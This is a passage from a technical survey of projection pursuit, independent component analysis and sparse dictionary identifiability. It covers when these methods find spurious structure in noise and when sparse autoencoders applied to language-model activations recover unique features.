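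Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, measured the greatest possible distortion. They used the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which is the root-mean-square distance that points must move to turn one histogram into another. In the limit, the projection of noise farthest from a standard Gaussian is at a distance of exactly

$$W_2 = \sqrt{d/n}.$$

In 768 dimensions, this is 0.28 with ten thousand points and 0.028 with a million. The projection onto the sample's leading principal component reaches this value. It is a wider Gaussian, with standard deviation $1+\sqrt{d/n}$. PCA therefore has the same problem as other searches. With ten thousand points of pure noise in 768 dimensions, the leading component has a variance of about 1.63, although the true variance is one in every direction. Montanari and Zhou also proved that when $n$ exceeds $d$, no direction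 collapses the whole sample onto a few values.

A misleading direction might exist but be too hard to find. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) determined exactly which false patterns a broad class of algorithms can find. When the data change, the output of these algorithms changes by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and the multiple does not grow with the dimension. The class includes many gradient-based searches.

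Their answer is easiest to describe for the sizes of the projected values, ignoring their signs. Imagine each value as the end of a random walk that starts at zero and runs for one unit of time. If every step has the standard size, the endpoints form a standard Gaussian. An algorithm in this class can, in effect, change the step size $\sigma_t$ at time $t$ in response to the path so far, but only within the budget

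$$E\big[(\sigma_t - 1)^2\big] \le d/n \quad \text{at every } t.$$

The search can reach only the patterns that such walks produce and the limits of those patterns. A walk that uses its whole budget on a constant step size of $1+\sqrt{d/n}$ produces Montanari and Zhou's wide Gaussian, so the most distant false pattern is also easy to find. When signs matter, the walk can also drift, which uses part of the same budget.

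Huang and colleagues think a projection outside the reachable set suggests real structure. For gradient-based searches, the reachable set is a more precise baseline than the set of all projections that exist in the noise, especially since nobody has fully described the latter yet. It still assumes independent Gaussian data, an assumption that doesn't hold for activations.

### One point among a million

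These limits apply to the histogram as a whole. With a million tokens, $d/n$ is tiny, so every projection of noise must look nearly Gaussian. Even then, an index can depend heavily on a part of the histogram too small to see.

Take one noise point, $x_1$, and aim the direction straight at it, so that $a = x_1/\|x_1\|$. The projection of $x_1$ is its own length, about $\sqrt d$. The other points had no influence on the direction, so their projections are standard Gaussian. The fourth moment of the sample is then about $3 + d^2/n$ and its variance about $1 + d/n$, which gives

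$$\text{excess kurtosis} \approx \frac{3 + d^2/n}{(1+d/n)^2} - 3,$$

or roughly $d^2/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

| Dimensions | Points | Excess kurtosis toward one noise point | Standard error for a direction fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 768 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 0.005 |
| 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.005 |

The true excess kurtosis is zero in every direction. Yet with 768 dimensions and a million points, the direction of a typical data point has a sample excess kurtosis of 0.6. A textbook test would put this about 120 standard errors from Gaussian, because the test assumes the direction was chosen without using the data. A full search would find higher values still. Aiming at the point farthest from the origin, instead of a typical one, raises the excess kurtosis to about 0.9. Whitening the sample first doesn't help. With ten thousand points, it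 raises the excess kurtosis from 50 to about 59.

Montanari and Zhou's bound helps explain why kurtosis is so vulnerable. A Wasserstein distance of $\sqrt{d/n}$ means that the squared movements of all $n$ points add up to about $d$. That movement can be spread over the whole sample, which gives the slightly wider Gaussian, or concentrated in one point that moves by $\sqrt d$. Both are equally far from Gaussian in Wasserstein distance, but kurtosis uses fourth powers, so the single point contributes $d^2$ to the sum. The histogram gets close to Gaussian once $n$ is much larger than $d$, but kurtosis needs $n$ to be much larger than $d^2$, which is about 590,000 for 768 dimensions and 5.3 million for 2,304.

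Jones and Sibson's moment index has the same problem. With 2,304 dimensions and a million points, it scores the direction toward one noise point at about 0.58, seven times the score of a perfectly balanced on-off feature. Skewness is less sensitive to single points, since each contributes only $d^{3/2}/n$. The $\log\cosh$ objective of ICA is much less sensitive because it grows only linearly for large values. In the case where kurtosis reaches 50, the average of $\log\cosh$ moves by about 0.003 from its Gaussian value of 0.375.

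*Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) gives a positive result for indices that measure the whole histogram. If $d/n = \gamma$ is small enough, the measured Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian is close to the true distance in all directions at once, so searching over directions cannot inflate it much. The error is at most $\sqrt{\gamma\log(1/\gamma)}$ plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. For 768 dimensions and a million points, the first term is 0.07, while two tight, equal clusters are 0.64 away from a Gaussian in $W_2$. But the guarantee requires light tails, and its constants get worse as the tails get heavier. A feature that is on for one token in a thousand is more than 31 standard deviations out when it fires, so the guarantee is weakest for the kind of feature that sparse methods are designed to find.

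### Spikes and bumps

ICA users met this failure in practice. In *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, Särelä and Vigário (2003) warned them about two kinds of false component. One is flat except for a spike, and ICA methods based on higher-order statistics return it when there are too few samples or a lot of noise. It is the time-series version of a direction aimed at one data point. The gradient of a fourth-moment index weights each point by the cube of its projection, so the direction moves further toward whichever point is already most extreme.

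The other kind appears when the power spectrum follows a $1/f$ curve, meaning that slow fluctuations carry most of the power. Neighbouring samples then resemble one another, so a direction that gives a large value at one moment also gives large values at the moments around it, and the component shows a bump instead of a spike. Särelä and Vigário demonstrated both kinds in artificial signals and in magnetoencephalograms, which record the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. They considered bumps the more severe problem, one that the strict ICA model cannot solve. That model ignores the order of the samples, so a hundred similar neighbours count as a hundred independent observations, even though they contain far less information. They proposed estimating the ICA model more robustly or modelling more about the data, such as its behaviour over time.

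A false peak is more likely to mislead a search when the real peaks are hard to detect from the starting point. *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* (2026) shows that a direction mixing $R$ independent sources in roughly equal amounts has an excess kurtosis that falls as $1/R$, even with unlimited data. This follows from the fourth-power rule, since each source has weight $1/\sqrt R$, which multiplies its kurtosis by $1/R^2$, and the mixture sums $R$ such terms. For such a mixture to stand out from sampling error, $R$ must be below roughly $\kappa_{\max}\sqrt T$, where $\kappa_{\max}$ bounds the kurtosis of the sources and $T$ is the number of samples. With a bound of 5 and ten thousand samples, the limit is about 500 sources. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because ICA still has to find the rare directions that isolate a single source.

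### Searching fewer directions

If the problem is too many directions, one remedy is to search fewer. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, studied how much this helps when searching for two clusters, which have low kurtosis. In their model, the signal lies in a small subspace and every perpendicular direction contains only Gaussian noise.

An unrestricted search for low kurtosis can fail completely. If the number of points $n$ is even and the noise has at least $n-1$ dimensions, some pure-noise direction projects half the points onto one value and half onto another. Its measured excess kurtosis is $-2$, the lowest possible value, and no direction in a small signal subspace can match it. With fewer noise dimensions, the points no longer fall on exactly two values, but false minima remain and get deeper as noise dimensions are added.

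Restricting the search to the signal subspace removes these directions at no cost. Mixing noise into a signal direction multiplies its true kurtosis by a factor between zero and one, so if the clusters have negative kurtosis, the true minimum always lies inside the subspace. The number of points that suffices for the restricted search then grows roughly as

$$n \propto \frac{d_{\text{search}}}{\kappa_\star^2},$$

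where $d_{\text{search}}$ is the number of dimensions searched and $\kappa_\star$ is the kurtosis of the true direction.

The signal subspace is usually unknown in applications, and PCA is a common way to estimate it. Grozavescu and Girolami compared the weakest signal that PCA could locate with the weakest one that a kurtosis search could find when given the exact subspace. Their theory suggests that the ratio of the search's threshold to PCA's should grow as $(n/d^2)^{1/8}$. In 11 simulated settings covering five orders of magnitude in $n/d^2$, the fitted exponent was 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.118 to 0.174. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 points, PCA needed a signal 2.4 times as strong as the search did. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 points, the search needed a signal 2.3 times as strong as PCA did. The hard step therefore shifts from finding the subspace to finding the direction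 inside it as data become more plentiful.

Doubling the number of dimensions searched, $d_{\text{search}}$, raised the required signal strength by about 25%, compared with the 9% that the theory predicted. Grozavescu and Girolami describe their scaling law as empirically supported, not proved. The point at which the two thresholds cross also moved by two orders of magnitude when they changed which signal direction had the largest variance.

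Knowing how the data were recorded can also narrow a search. In *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data*, Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta (2021) search images for directions that combine one pattern over the rows with one over the columns. For a brain scan slice of 64 by 64 pixels, this leaves 126 free parameters instead of 4,095. Language model activations have no such obvious grid. One can always keep only the leading principal components, but this would discard truth directions that hold 1% or less of the variance.

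### Token counts and rare features

Activations are cheap to collect, so $n$ can be made very large. For rare features this is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that a feature fires on $m$ of the $n$ tokens and shifts the activation by $s$ noise standard deviations along its own direction. If firing is rare, the excess kurtosis in that direction is about $ms^4/n$. A direction aimed at a single noise point scores about $d^2/n$. The feature therefore scores higher only if

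$$s > \frac{\sqrt d}{m^{1/4}},$$

and the total number of tokens has dropped out. In 768 dimensions, a feature that fires 100 times must shift the activation by at least 8.8 standard deviations, and one that fires 10,000 times by 2.8. A million tokens in which a feature fires 100 times are, for the purpose of finding that feature, closer to a sample of 100. Collecting more tokens helps only to the extent that the feature fires more often.

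Tokens are also not independent draws. Words in the same document share a topic, a style and much of their context, and some text is repeated exactly. Suppose 50 documents in a sample begin with the same licence notice. A model that reads from left to right computes identical activations for every copy. If the other points were Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, with a million points in all, a direction aimed at one token of the notice would align with all 50 copies of that token and score about 27, compared with 0.6 if the token appeared only once. This is the same effect as Särelä and Vigário's bump. The direction reflects real repetition in the sample, but its score is not evidence that the network has a feature for licence notices.

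### Sparse directions are not sparse codes

Bickel and colleagues found one case in which noise does not produce spurious structure even if $d/n$ does not shrink. If the search considers only directions that use few of the $d$ variables, so that the number of nonzero entries in $a$ becomes negligible compared with $n$, every projection of Gaussian noise looks Gaussian in the limit. The restriction helps because a direction that uses all 768 variables, as in the single-point example, can add up the contributions of every coordinate of $x_1$ and reach a distance of about 28. A direction restricted to the ten largest coordinates reaches only about 9, and with ten thousand points its excess kurtosis is about 0.6 instead of 50.

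This protection does not extend to sparse autoencoders, because the theorem limits how many variables one direction uses, while L0 counts how many latents are active on one input. A latent that fires on one token in a million can still read from and write to all 768 coordinates, and the basic SAE loss does not discourage this. In the extreme case, a dictionary with as many latents as data points could assign one latent to each noise point. It would reconstruct the whole sample perfectly with an L0 of one, and every direction in it would be a spike.

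Individual neurons are much closer to what the theorem covers, because a single neuron is a direction with one nonzero entry. Scoring 768 neurons on a million points of Gaussian noise means choosing the best of 768 fixed directions, so the highest kurtosis should be only a few standard errors from zero. An analyst loses this protection against spurious structure by whitening the activations in a way that mixes the neurons and then looking for sparse directions in the new coordinates.

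### Comparing maxima

The most direct check is to run the same search on data that have no structure and see what score it reaches. An analyst generates noise with as many points and dimensions as the real activations and the same covariance, then repeats the whole procedure on it, including any whitening, PCA, restarts and stopping rules. Each noise run contributes its highest score. If $b$ of $B$ noise runs score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

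$$\frac{b+1}{B+1},$$

so 99 noise runs that all fall short give a value of 0.01. When a method returns many components, comparing each of them with the noise maxima also allows for the number of components examined.

Directions found by a search need to be compared with the results of the same search on noise, rather than with random directions, which haven't been optimised. In Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions and a million points, the highest excess kurtosis among 32,768 random directions (the number Liu and Han scored per layer) would be about 0.02. Simply aiming a direction at one of the points gives 0.6. A score of 0.5 would therefore look remarkable compared with the random directions, even though a search of the same noise could easily match it.

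The choice of noise matters too. Gaussian noise with a matching covariance lacks the unequal lengths of real activations and the exact copies that repeated text produces, so a search might score higher on real activations for either reason. A closer match keeps the length of each whitened activation but randomizes its direction, giving exact copies the same direction. This test is stricter, and can be too strict, because a strong feature lengthens the activations in which it fires, which raises the noise scores as well. Running both comparisons shows whether a high score depends on lengths and repetition. Neither replaces a comparison with a random-weight network, whose activations can still carry structure from the text.

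Splitting the data provides another check, because a direction aimed at one noise point has a kurtosis close to zero on a new sample. But splitting does not help the search find a better direction. Grozavescu and Girolami showed this by searching one part of their data and using the other to choose among the candidates. With 800 validation points, a false candidate could score higher than the true direction by chance. With 12,800, the true direction scored higher, but it was never among the candidates the search produced.

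## When does an objective have only one right answer?

More data reduces the risk of mistaking noise for structure, but it can't always determine which directions to choose. Even with unlimited data, two different sets of directions can describe the data equally well and so score the same on the objective. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which this cannot happen.

### Rotations and Comon's theorem

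Suppose that the ICA model $x = As$ is true and that the sources have variance one. The covariance of $x$ is then $AA^\top$. In 768 dimensions the mixing matrix $A$ has 589,824 unknown entries, but a symmetric matrix of that size contains only 295,296 separate numbers. Whitening uses all of them. It leaves $z = Qs$, where $Q$ is an unknown rotation (possibly with a reflection), and the 294,528 missing numbers are its angles. Variances and correlations cannot supply these angles, because for any rotation $R$,

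$$\mathrm{Cov}(Rz) = R\,I\,R^\top = I.$$

If the sources are Gaussian, no objective can recover the columns of $A$ from the data alone. The density of a whitened Gaussian cloud depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the cloud leaves its distribution unchanged. PCA still returns definite axes for unwhitened Gaussian data if the variances along them differ, but only because it requires the axes to be perpendicular, and the columns of $A$ need not be.

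Two independent uniform sources behave differently. Their points fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond with the same covariance. But the two coordinates now depend on each other, because a point near the left or right corner must have a vertical coordinate close to zero.

Pierre Comon proved the general result in 1994. If the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian and $A$ is invertible, then the data determine the sources up to their order, sign and scale. A calculation in the plane shows why. Suppose that a rotated pair,

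$$y_1 = \cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2, \qquad y_2 = -\sin\theta\, s_1 + \cos\theta\, s_2,$$

is also independent. All cross-cumulants of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the joint versions of quantities such as kurtosis, must then be zero. If $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the excess kurtoses of the sources, two of these conditions are

$$\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta\,(\kappa_1+\kappa_2) = 0, \qquad \cos\theta\,\sin\theta\,(\sin^2\theta\,\kappa_2 - \cos^2\theta\,\kappa_1) = 0.$$

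Unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the first gives $\kappa_2 = -\kappa_1$, and the second then gives $\kappa_1 = 0$. By the same argument, every cumulant above the second is zero, so both sources are Gaussian. If either source is not Gaussian, the only rotations that preserve independence are those that swap the sources or flip their signs. The full proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which doesn't need the cumulants to exist.

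If several sources are Gaussian, the damage is limited. The non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable, and only the Gaussian ones can rotate among themselves.

### More sources than dimensions

Comon's theorem applies only when the mixing matrix is invertible, so it doesn't cover superposition, where there are more directions than dimensions. Eriksson and Koivunen showed in 2004 that the directions are still identifiable in that case if no source is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel.

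For example, when three rarely active sources generate points in a plane, most points away from the origin lie on one of three lines. Plotting enough points shows the directions of these lines.

Even if the directions are known exactly, the source values can't be recovered from the points alone, because each point gives only two equations for three unknowns. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, they add up to zero, so raising all three sources by the same amount leaves the point where it was. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that three features that are all on with equal strength give the same activation as three that are all off. No decoder, however complex, can distinguish these cases. Recovering the values requires a further assumption about which combinations occur, and sparse dictionary methods assume that few sources are active at once.

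### When a sparse code is unique

A code is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its coefficients are nonzero. For a known dictionary $D$, every $k$-sparse code is unique exactly when

$$Da = Db \ \Rightarrow\ a = b \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } a, b.$$

The spark condition requires different $k$-sparse codes to produce different vectors. The difference between two such codes involves at most $2k$ directions, so the condition holds if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent.

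Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that with enough varied data the same spark condition also makes an unknown dictionary unique, up to order and scale. Their proof is short for $k=1$. Suppose the data include a nonzero multiple of each direction in $D$, and a second dictionary of the same size also codes every point with a single direction. Each direction in $D$ must then be parallel to one in the second dictionary. No two directions in $D$ can be parallel to the same one, because they would then be parallel to each other and violate the spark condition. The two dictionaries are therefore the same up to order and scale. For larger $k$, the data that use a given set of $k$ directions span a $k$-dimensional subspace. The second dictionary must reproduce these subspaces, and their intersections determine the individual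 directions.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a similar result in 2006, but they assumed that the competing dictionary also satisfied the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer dropped this assumption, so their theorem rules out every competing dictionary of the same size that codes the data as sparsely.

Real data never fit exactly, and nobody knows the true size of the dictionary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) addresses both problems. For small enough noise, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise. If the analyst's dictionary is too large, the theorem can still guarantee that some of its directions are correct. The data also need not contain every combination of active directions. For example, if a dictionary has 16,384 directions with 128 active at a time, one can arrange them in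 a 128 by 128 grid and use only the 256 combinations given by its rows and columns. Each direction is the only one shared by its row and its column. With these combinations, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary with 1,000 extra directions contains all but 1,000 of the true ones.

These theorems use far more data than any SAE is trained on. For random codes, Hillar and Sommer's guarantee uses $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples, where $m$ is the number of directions and $k$ is the number active in each sample. With 16,384 directions, this is about 15 quadrillion samples if four are active, and a number with more than 200 digits if 80 are active. Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the number of combinations of active directions but still require a vast number of samples for each. These amounts are sufficient but may not be necessary, and practical methods may need far fewer samples.

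### Coherence in 2,304 dimensions

Garfinkle and Hillar also showed that almost every dictionary in $n$ dimensions satisfies the spark condition if $n \ge 2k$. In 2,304 dimensions, this allows up to 1,152 active directions. But some of these dictionaries have two nearly parallel directions, and even slight noise makes the coefficients of those directions unrecoverable. Checking the condition for a particular dictionary is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

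Coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between any two directions in a dictionary of unit vectors:

$$\mu = \max_{i\ne j} |d_i^\top d_j|.$$

Suppose that some combination of $p$ directions adds up to zero, and let $c_i$ be its largest coefficient in absolute value. Measuring the sum along $d_i$ gives

$$|c_i| = \Big|\sum_{j \ne i} c_j\, d_j^\top d_i\Big| \le (p-1)\,\mu\,|c_i|,$$

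so $p$ must be at least $1 + 1/\mu$. Any smaller set of directions is linearly independent. A $k$-sparse code is therefore unique if $2k < 1 + 1/\mu$, or

$$k < \tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that minimising the sum of absolute coefficients, $\|z\|_1$, also finds the code under this condition.

Consider 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{2304} = 0.021$, but there are 134 million pairs, and the largest overlap among them is about 0.12. The condition then allows four active directions. Choosing the directions more carefully helps only up to a point, because the Welch bound limits how far apart they can be:

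$$\mu \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{16384-2304}{2304 \times 16383}} \approx 0.0193.$$

A dictionary that reached this bound would guarantee unique codes with up to 26 active directions. SAEs of this size often have 80 or more active latents.

Their codes may still be unambiguous, because the coherence limit is based on the worst pair of directions and assumes that all the overlaps in a code could be that bad at once. Restricted isometry instead requires each sparse combination of directions to have roughly the same length as its coefficient vector. Random dictionaries can have this property for every code with up to about $n/\log(m/k)$ active directions, ignoring a constant factor. This bound grows much faster with $n$ than the coherence limit.

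Average-case results allow more active directions because they let recovery fail for a few combinations. Donoho and Tanner worked out how many directions can be active in a typical code before $\ell_1$ minimisation stops recovering it from exact data. For a random dictionary of this size, their theory gives a limit of about 490 active directions.

| Guarantee for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions | Most active directions |
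|---|---|
| Every code, random dictionary, from coherence | 4 |
| Every code, lowest coherence the Welch bound permits | 26 |
| Typical codes, random dictionary, $\ell_1$ minimisation | about 490 |
| Every code, almost every dictionary, exact data and unlimited computation | 1,152 |

With 80 active latents, a unique code is therefore plausible if the dictionary resembles a random one and the active sets resemble random draws. Neither condition is guaranteed in a trained network, because features with related meanings may have similar directions and also tend to occur together. This combination is rare under the assumptions of average-case theory.

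The last two rows also assume a search for the best sparse code, while an ordinary SAE encoder applies one linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the difference on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. They trained pairs of SAEs whose latents could take negative values. The active sets in a pair overlapped by 91% when a standard search algorithm coded the data with each learned dictionary, but by only 49% when the SAEs' own encoders did. Using an encoder that refined its code over five steps, and training it with a dictionary penalty, raised the overlap to 99.7% with almost no reconstruction error. The SAE codes had 40 active latents, whereas coherence guarantees recovery only up to about three for a random dictionary of this size, so typical codes can be recoverable far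 beyond the worst-case limit.

### Curved mixtures

So far, each activation has been a weighted sum of fixed directions. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, independence no longer picks out an answer. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999 with a construction that works for almost any continuous data. For two variables, set

$$y_1 = F(x_1), \qquad y_2 = F(x_2 \mid x_1),$$

where $F(x_1)$ is the share of points with a lower value of $x_1$, and $F(x_2 \mid x_1)$ is the share with a lower $x_2$ among points that have the same $x_1$. Both outputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The second has the same distribution whatever the value of the first, so the two are independent. Starting with $x_2$ instead gives another independent pair, usually a different one.

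When the mixture can be nonlinear, independence doesn't determine a unique answer, even if the sources are non-Gaussian. One can stretch each source until its histogram is a standard Gaussian, rotate the result by any angle and still have independent components. Comon's theorem solves this rotation problem only for linear mixtures.

Disentanglement methods try to learn a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor, such as an object's colour or position. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the distribution of the coordinates unchanged. A method that uses only the data therefore can't distinguish the mixed coordinates from the original ones. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to select the well-disentangled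 ones without labels.

An impossibility result of this kind holds only if nothing restricts the mixing or the sources. One way to restore identifiability is to record an auxiliary variable, such as the time segment or class that each point came from. Take two independent Gaussian sources whose variances are equal in one segment but are $v_1$ and $v_2$ in another. Rotating them by $\theta$ changes nothing in the first segment. In the second it creates a covariance of

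$$(v_2 - v_1)\sin\theta\cos\theta,$$

which is zero only for multiples of 90 degrees, unless the variances are equal. The segment labels make even Gaussian sources identifiable. Hyvärinen and Morioka used changes between time segments to identify nonlinear mixtures in 2016, and later work extended the idea to other auxiliary variables. The sources must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and their distributions must change with it in enough different ways.

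Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, try to connect this theory to trained networks. They start from a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about classifiers, where class labels supply the extra information. Under a particular model of how the data arose, a network that reaches the lowest possible classification loss represents the underlying variables up to a linear map. Sparse coding would then recover the variables from this representation. But the two steps rest on different assumptions. The classifier theorem requires as many dimensions as variables and places the variables on a sphere, where they are usually dense, while the sparse coding step assumes sparse variables that outnumber the dimensions. Because of this mismatch, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, their argument is a research programme and not yet a proof that sparse coding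 recovers a network's features.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

The results for sparse dictionaries concern the best possible code, not what an SAE learns in training. In 2025, two groups studied the SAE itself.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, considered SAEs that have no bias or sparsity penalty and use the same weights in the encoder and decoder. One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first feature lies along the first axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is $(0.5,\ 1.0-0.8) = (0.5,\ 0.2)$. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for the three features. It misses the third and ranks the first above the second, although the second is twice as strong.

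It still reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the mistake. Any values of the form $0.5$, $0.2+t$ and $t$ give the same activation, and the SAE outputs the sparsest of these, with $t=0$. Better training or a stronger encoder would not fix this, because no method could recover the true value of $t$ from the activation alone.

Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when features are extremely sparse. As the probability that each feature is off approaches one, the best SAE recovers the true features, and with the right number of latents this solution is unique up to the order of the latents. In this limit, inputs with two active features are negligible compared with inputs that have one, so the average number of active features per input must be well below one. The SAEs they trained on the language model Pythia-160M had 32 active latents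 per input.

The theorem also requires the angle between every pair of feature directions to be at least 90 degrees, which at most $2n$ directions can satisfy in $n$ dimensions. Their simulation put 200 features in 20 dimensions, five times this limit, and latents still responded to fewer features as the features became sparser. The trend therefore seems to hold even when the theorem's conditions are not met.

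Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features to be active at once. Their model requires

- nonnegative coefficients and a small number of active features that doesn't grow with the total number of features $n$,
- feature directions that are nearly perpendicular, and
- rare co-occurrence, so that among the inputs with one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below $1/\sqrt n$.

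Under these conditions, the smallest set of features that explains the data is unique, up to order, scale and a small error. A larger set can also explain the data, but only if it splits the original features into parts that can be combined to recover them.

The co-occurrence condition is hard to meet. For 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.8%, so a feature that is on for 1% of tokens violates the condition with every feature independent of it. Even if all features were independent and equally common, an average of 80 active at once would give each a frequency of about 0.5%, not far below the limit. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt n$, so the limit matters in practice as well as in the proof.

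Chen and colleagues also proved that a training method recovers all the features. Their practical algorithm, bias adaptation, adjusts the bias of each SAE neuron until the neuron fires at a chosen rate. The theorem covers a simpler version with a fixed negative bias $b$, random feature directions and features of comparable frequency and strength. It also shrinks the output of the SAE toward zero, so that the neurons stop affecting one another. Expanding the squared error for small outputs shows that each neuron then searches separately for a unit vector $w$ that maximises

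$$I(w) = E\big[u\,\sigma(u+b)\big], \qquad u = w^\top x,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth version of the function that sets negative values to zero. This is projection pursuit with an index that mainly rewards large positive projections. A neuron that starts out slightly aligned with a feature fires mostly on inputs that contain it, and each training step turns the neuron further toward the average of those inputs.

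The bias determines which features the index favours. If a feature is present in a fraction $f$ of inputs, the neurons that tend to learn it fire on more than $f$ but less than roughly $\sqrt f$ of the inputs. The proof needs many neurons, because each feature must by chance have one that starts close enough to it. With three equally strong features active per input and neurons that fire 1% of the time, it requires about a million neurons per feature, whereas the simulations needed at most three. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to an interaction between neurons that the proof removes. In ordinary training, once a neuron has learned a feature, the feature disappears from the remaining error and other neurons are less likely to learn it.

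Nelson and colleagues ask instead whether two SAEs trained separately on unlimited data would agree. They first prove that agreement on the dictionary is not enough. A small example shows how this can happen. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors and let $d_3 = (d_1+d_2)/\sqrt2$. Then

$$2d_1 + d_2 = d_1 + \sqrt2\,d_3,$$

so two SAEs with identical dictionaries could code the same activation with different pairs of latents.

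Their positive theorem assumes a weaker form of restricted isometry that applies only to the combinations of latents that occur in the data. If both SAEs satisfy it, reconstruct the data closely and use sufficiently varied combinations, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree. Unlike the spark condition, this property can be estimated in practice. For a set of active directions, Nelson and colleagues compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of overlaps and average their squared distances from one. On Pythia-160M, penalising this quantity reduced it from 0.183 to 0.114. Sets of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the size used in the test, would average about 0.103, so the penalised dictionary's directions were almost as well spread out as random ones.

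However, the measurement does not verify the theorem's condition. If an eigenvalue is zero, some combination of the directions cancels out and the codes are ambiguous, but one such eigenvalue among 80 adds only 0.0125 to the average. The theorem also becomes informative only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and these SAEs had errors of 15% to 18% of the squared length of the normalised activations. Separately trained SAEs still disagreed about many latents.

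### A unique answer to a false model

An identifiability theorem assumes that its model is true but provides no evidence for the model. ICA, for example, always returns uncorrelated components. If a network has two features with a correlation of 0.8, then even in the closest uncorrelated pair, each component would have a correlation of only 0.89 with its feature. The result might still be perfectly reproducible, and more data would only make the estimates of the wrong components more precise.

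Some failed assumptions can be detected in a method's output. If ICA components remain dependent on one another, the sources were not independent or the mixing was not linear. Other assumptions are harder to check. The recovery theorems require low coherence in the true dictionary, and low coherence in the learned dictionary doesn't establish this, because a method that favours well-separated directions can produce such a dictionary from features that overlap heavily. The true number of active features is even harder to check. In many SAEs the analyst sets the number of active latents before training, so the resulting L0 doesn't measure how many features the network had active.

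Garfinkle and Hillar offer a partial way around this. If a dictionary and its codes satisfy their conditions, then every equally sparse code from a dictionary of the same size must be nearly the same, whatever process generated the data. Checking these conditions generally takes too much computation. Even when they hold, the result compares only sparse descriptions with one another. The network's own 2,304 coordinates also describe each activation exactly, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the next layer uses the sparse description instead.

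Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between training runs because the true features of a real network are unknown. If two runs find different features, they can't both have found the one true set. Agreement is less conclusive, since two runs with the same objective can make the same mistake.

Access to the network can replace some assumptions about the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a result by Liu for functions of the form

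$$f(x) = \sum_i \sigma_i(v_i^\top x).$$

An algorithm that can choose the inputs $x$ and observe noisy values of $f$ can recover the directions $v_i$, even if there are more directions than dimensions and the response functions $\sigma_i$ differ. The inputs don't have to be sparse or independent, but $f$ must have this form and meet further conditions, and a layer inside a language model may not.

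## What did independent component analysis find in images and brain scans?

Neuroscientists have applied ICA to photographs and brain scans, where they could check its output against evidence the algorithm had not used. They could compare the results for photographs with recordings of cells in the visual cortex, and the results for brain scans with what researchers had chosen to show people in the experiments.

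### The distribution an algorithm assumes

Comon's theorem allows any sources as long as at most one is Gaussian, but practical algorithms usually assume more. Suppose that every source has the density $p$, and let the rows $w_j$ of $W = A^{-1}$ be the filters that recover the sources. The log-likelihood of a data point $x$ is then

$$\log|\det W| + \sum_j \log p(w_j^\top x).$$

On whitened data the filters are perpendicular unit vectors, so the first term is constant and the search depends only on the average of $\log p$. An ICA algorithm's contrast function is the function it averages in this way, and choosing one amounts to choosing $p$.

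InfoMax, an algorithm from 1995, seems to work differently. It passes each output through an S-shaped function $g$ and maximises the joint entropy of the results. But this entropy equals

$$H(x) + \log|\det W| + \sum_j E\big[\log g'(w_j^\top x)\big],$$

which is the average log-likelihood with $g'$ in place of $p$, plus a constant. The standard choice, $g(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, therefore assumes that the sources follow a logistic distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 1.2. Sparse coding penalties have the same interpretation.

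| Assumed density | Cost to minimise | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $u^2$ | Constant on whitened data, so all rotations tie |
| Logistic | $\log\cosh(u/2)$ | InfoMax |
| Laplace | $\lvert u\rvert$ | The basic SAE penalty |
| Cauchy | $\log(1+u^2)$ | Sparse coding of images |

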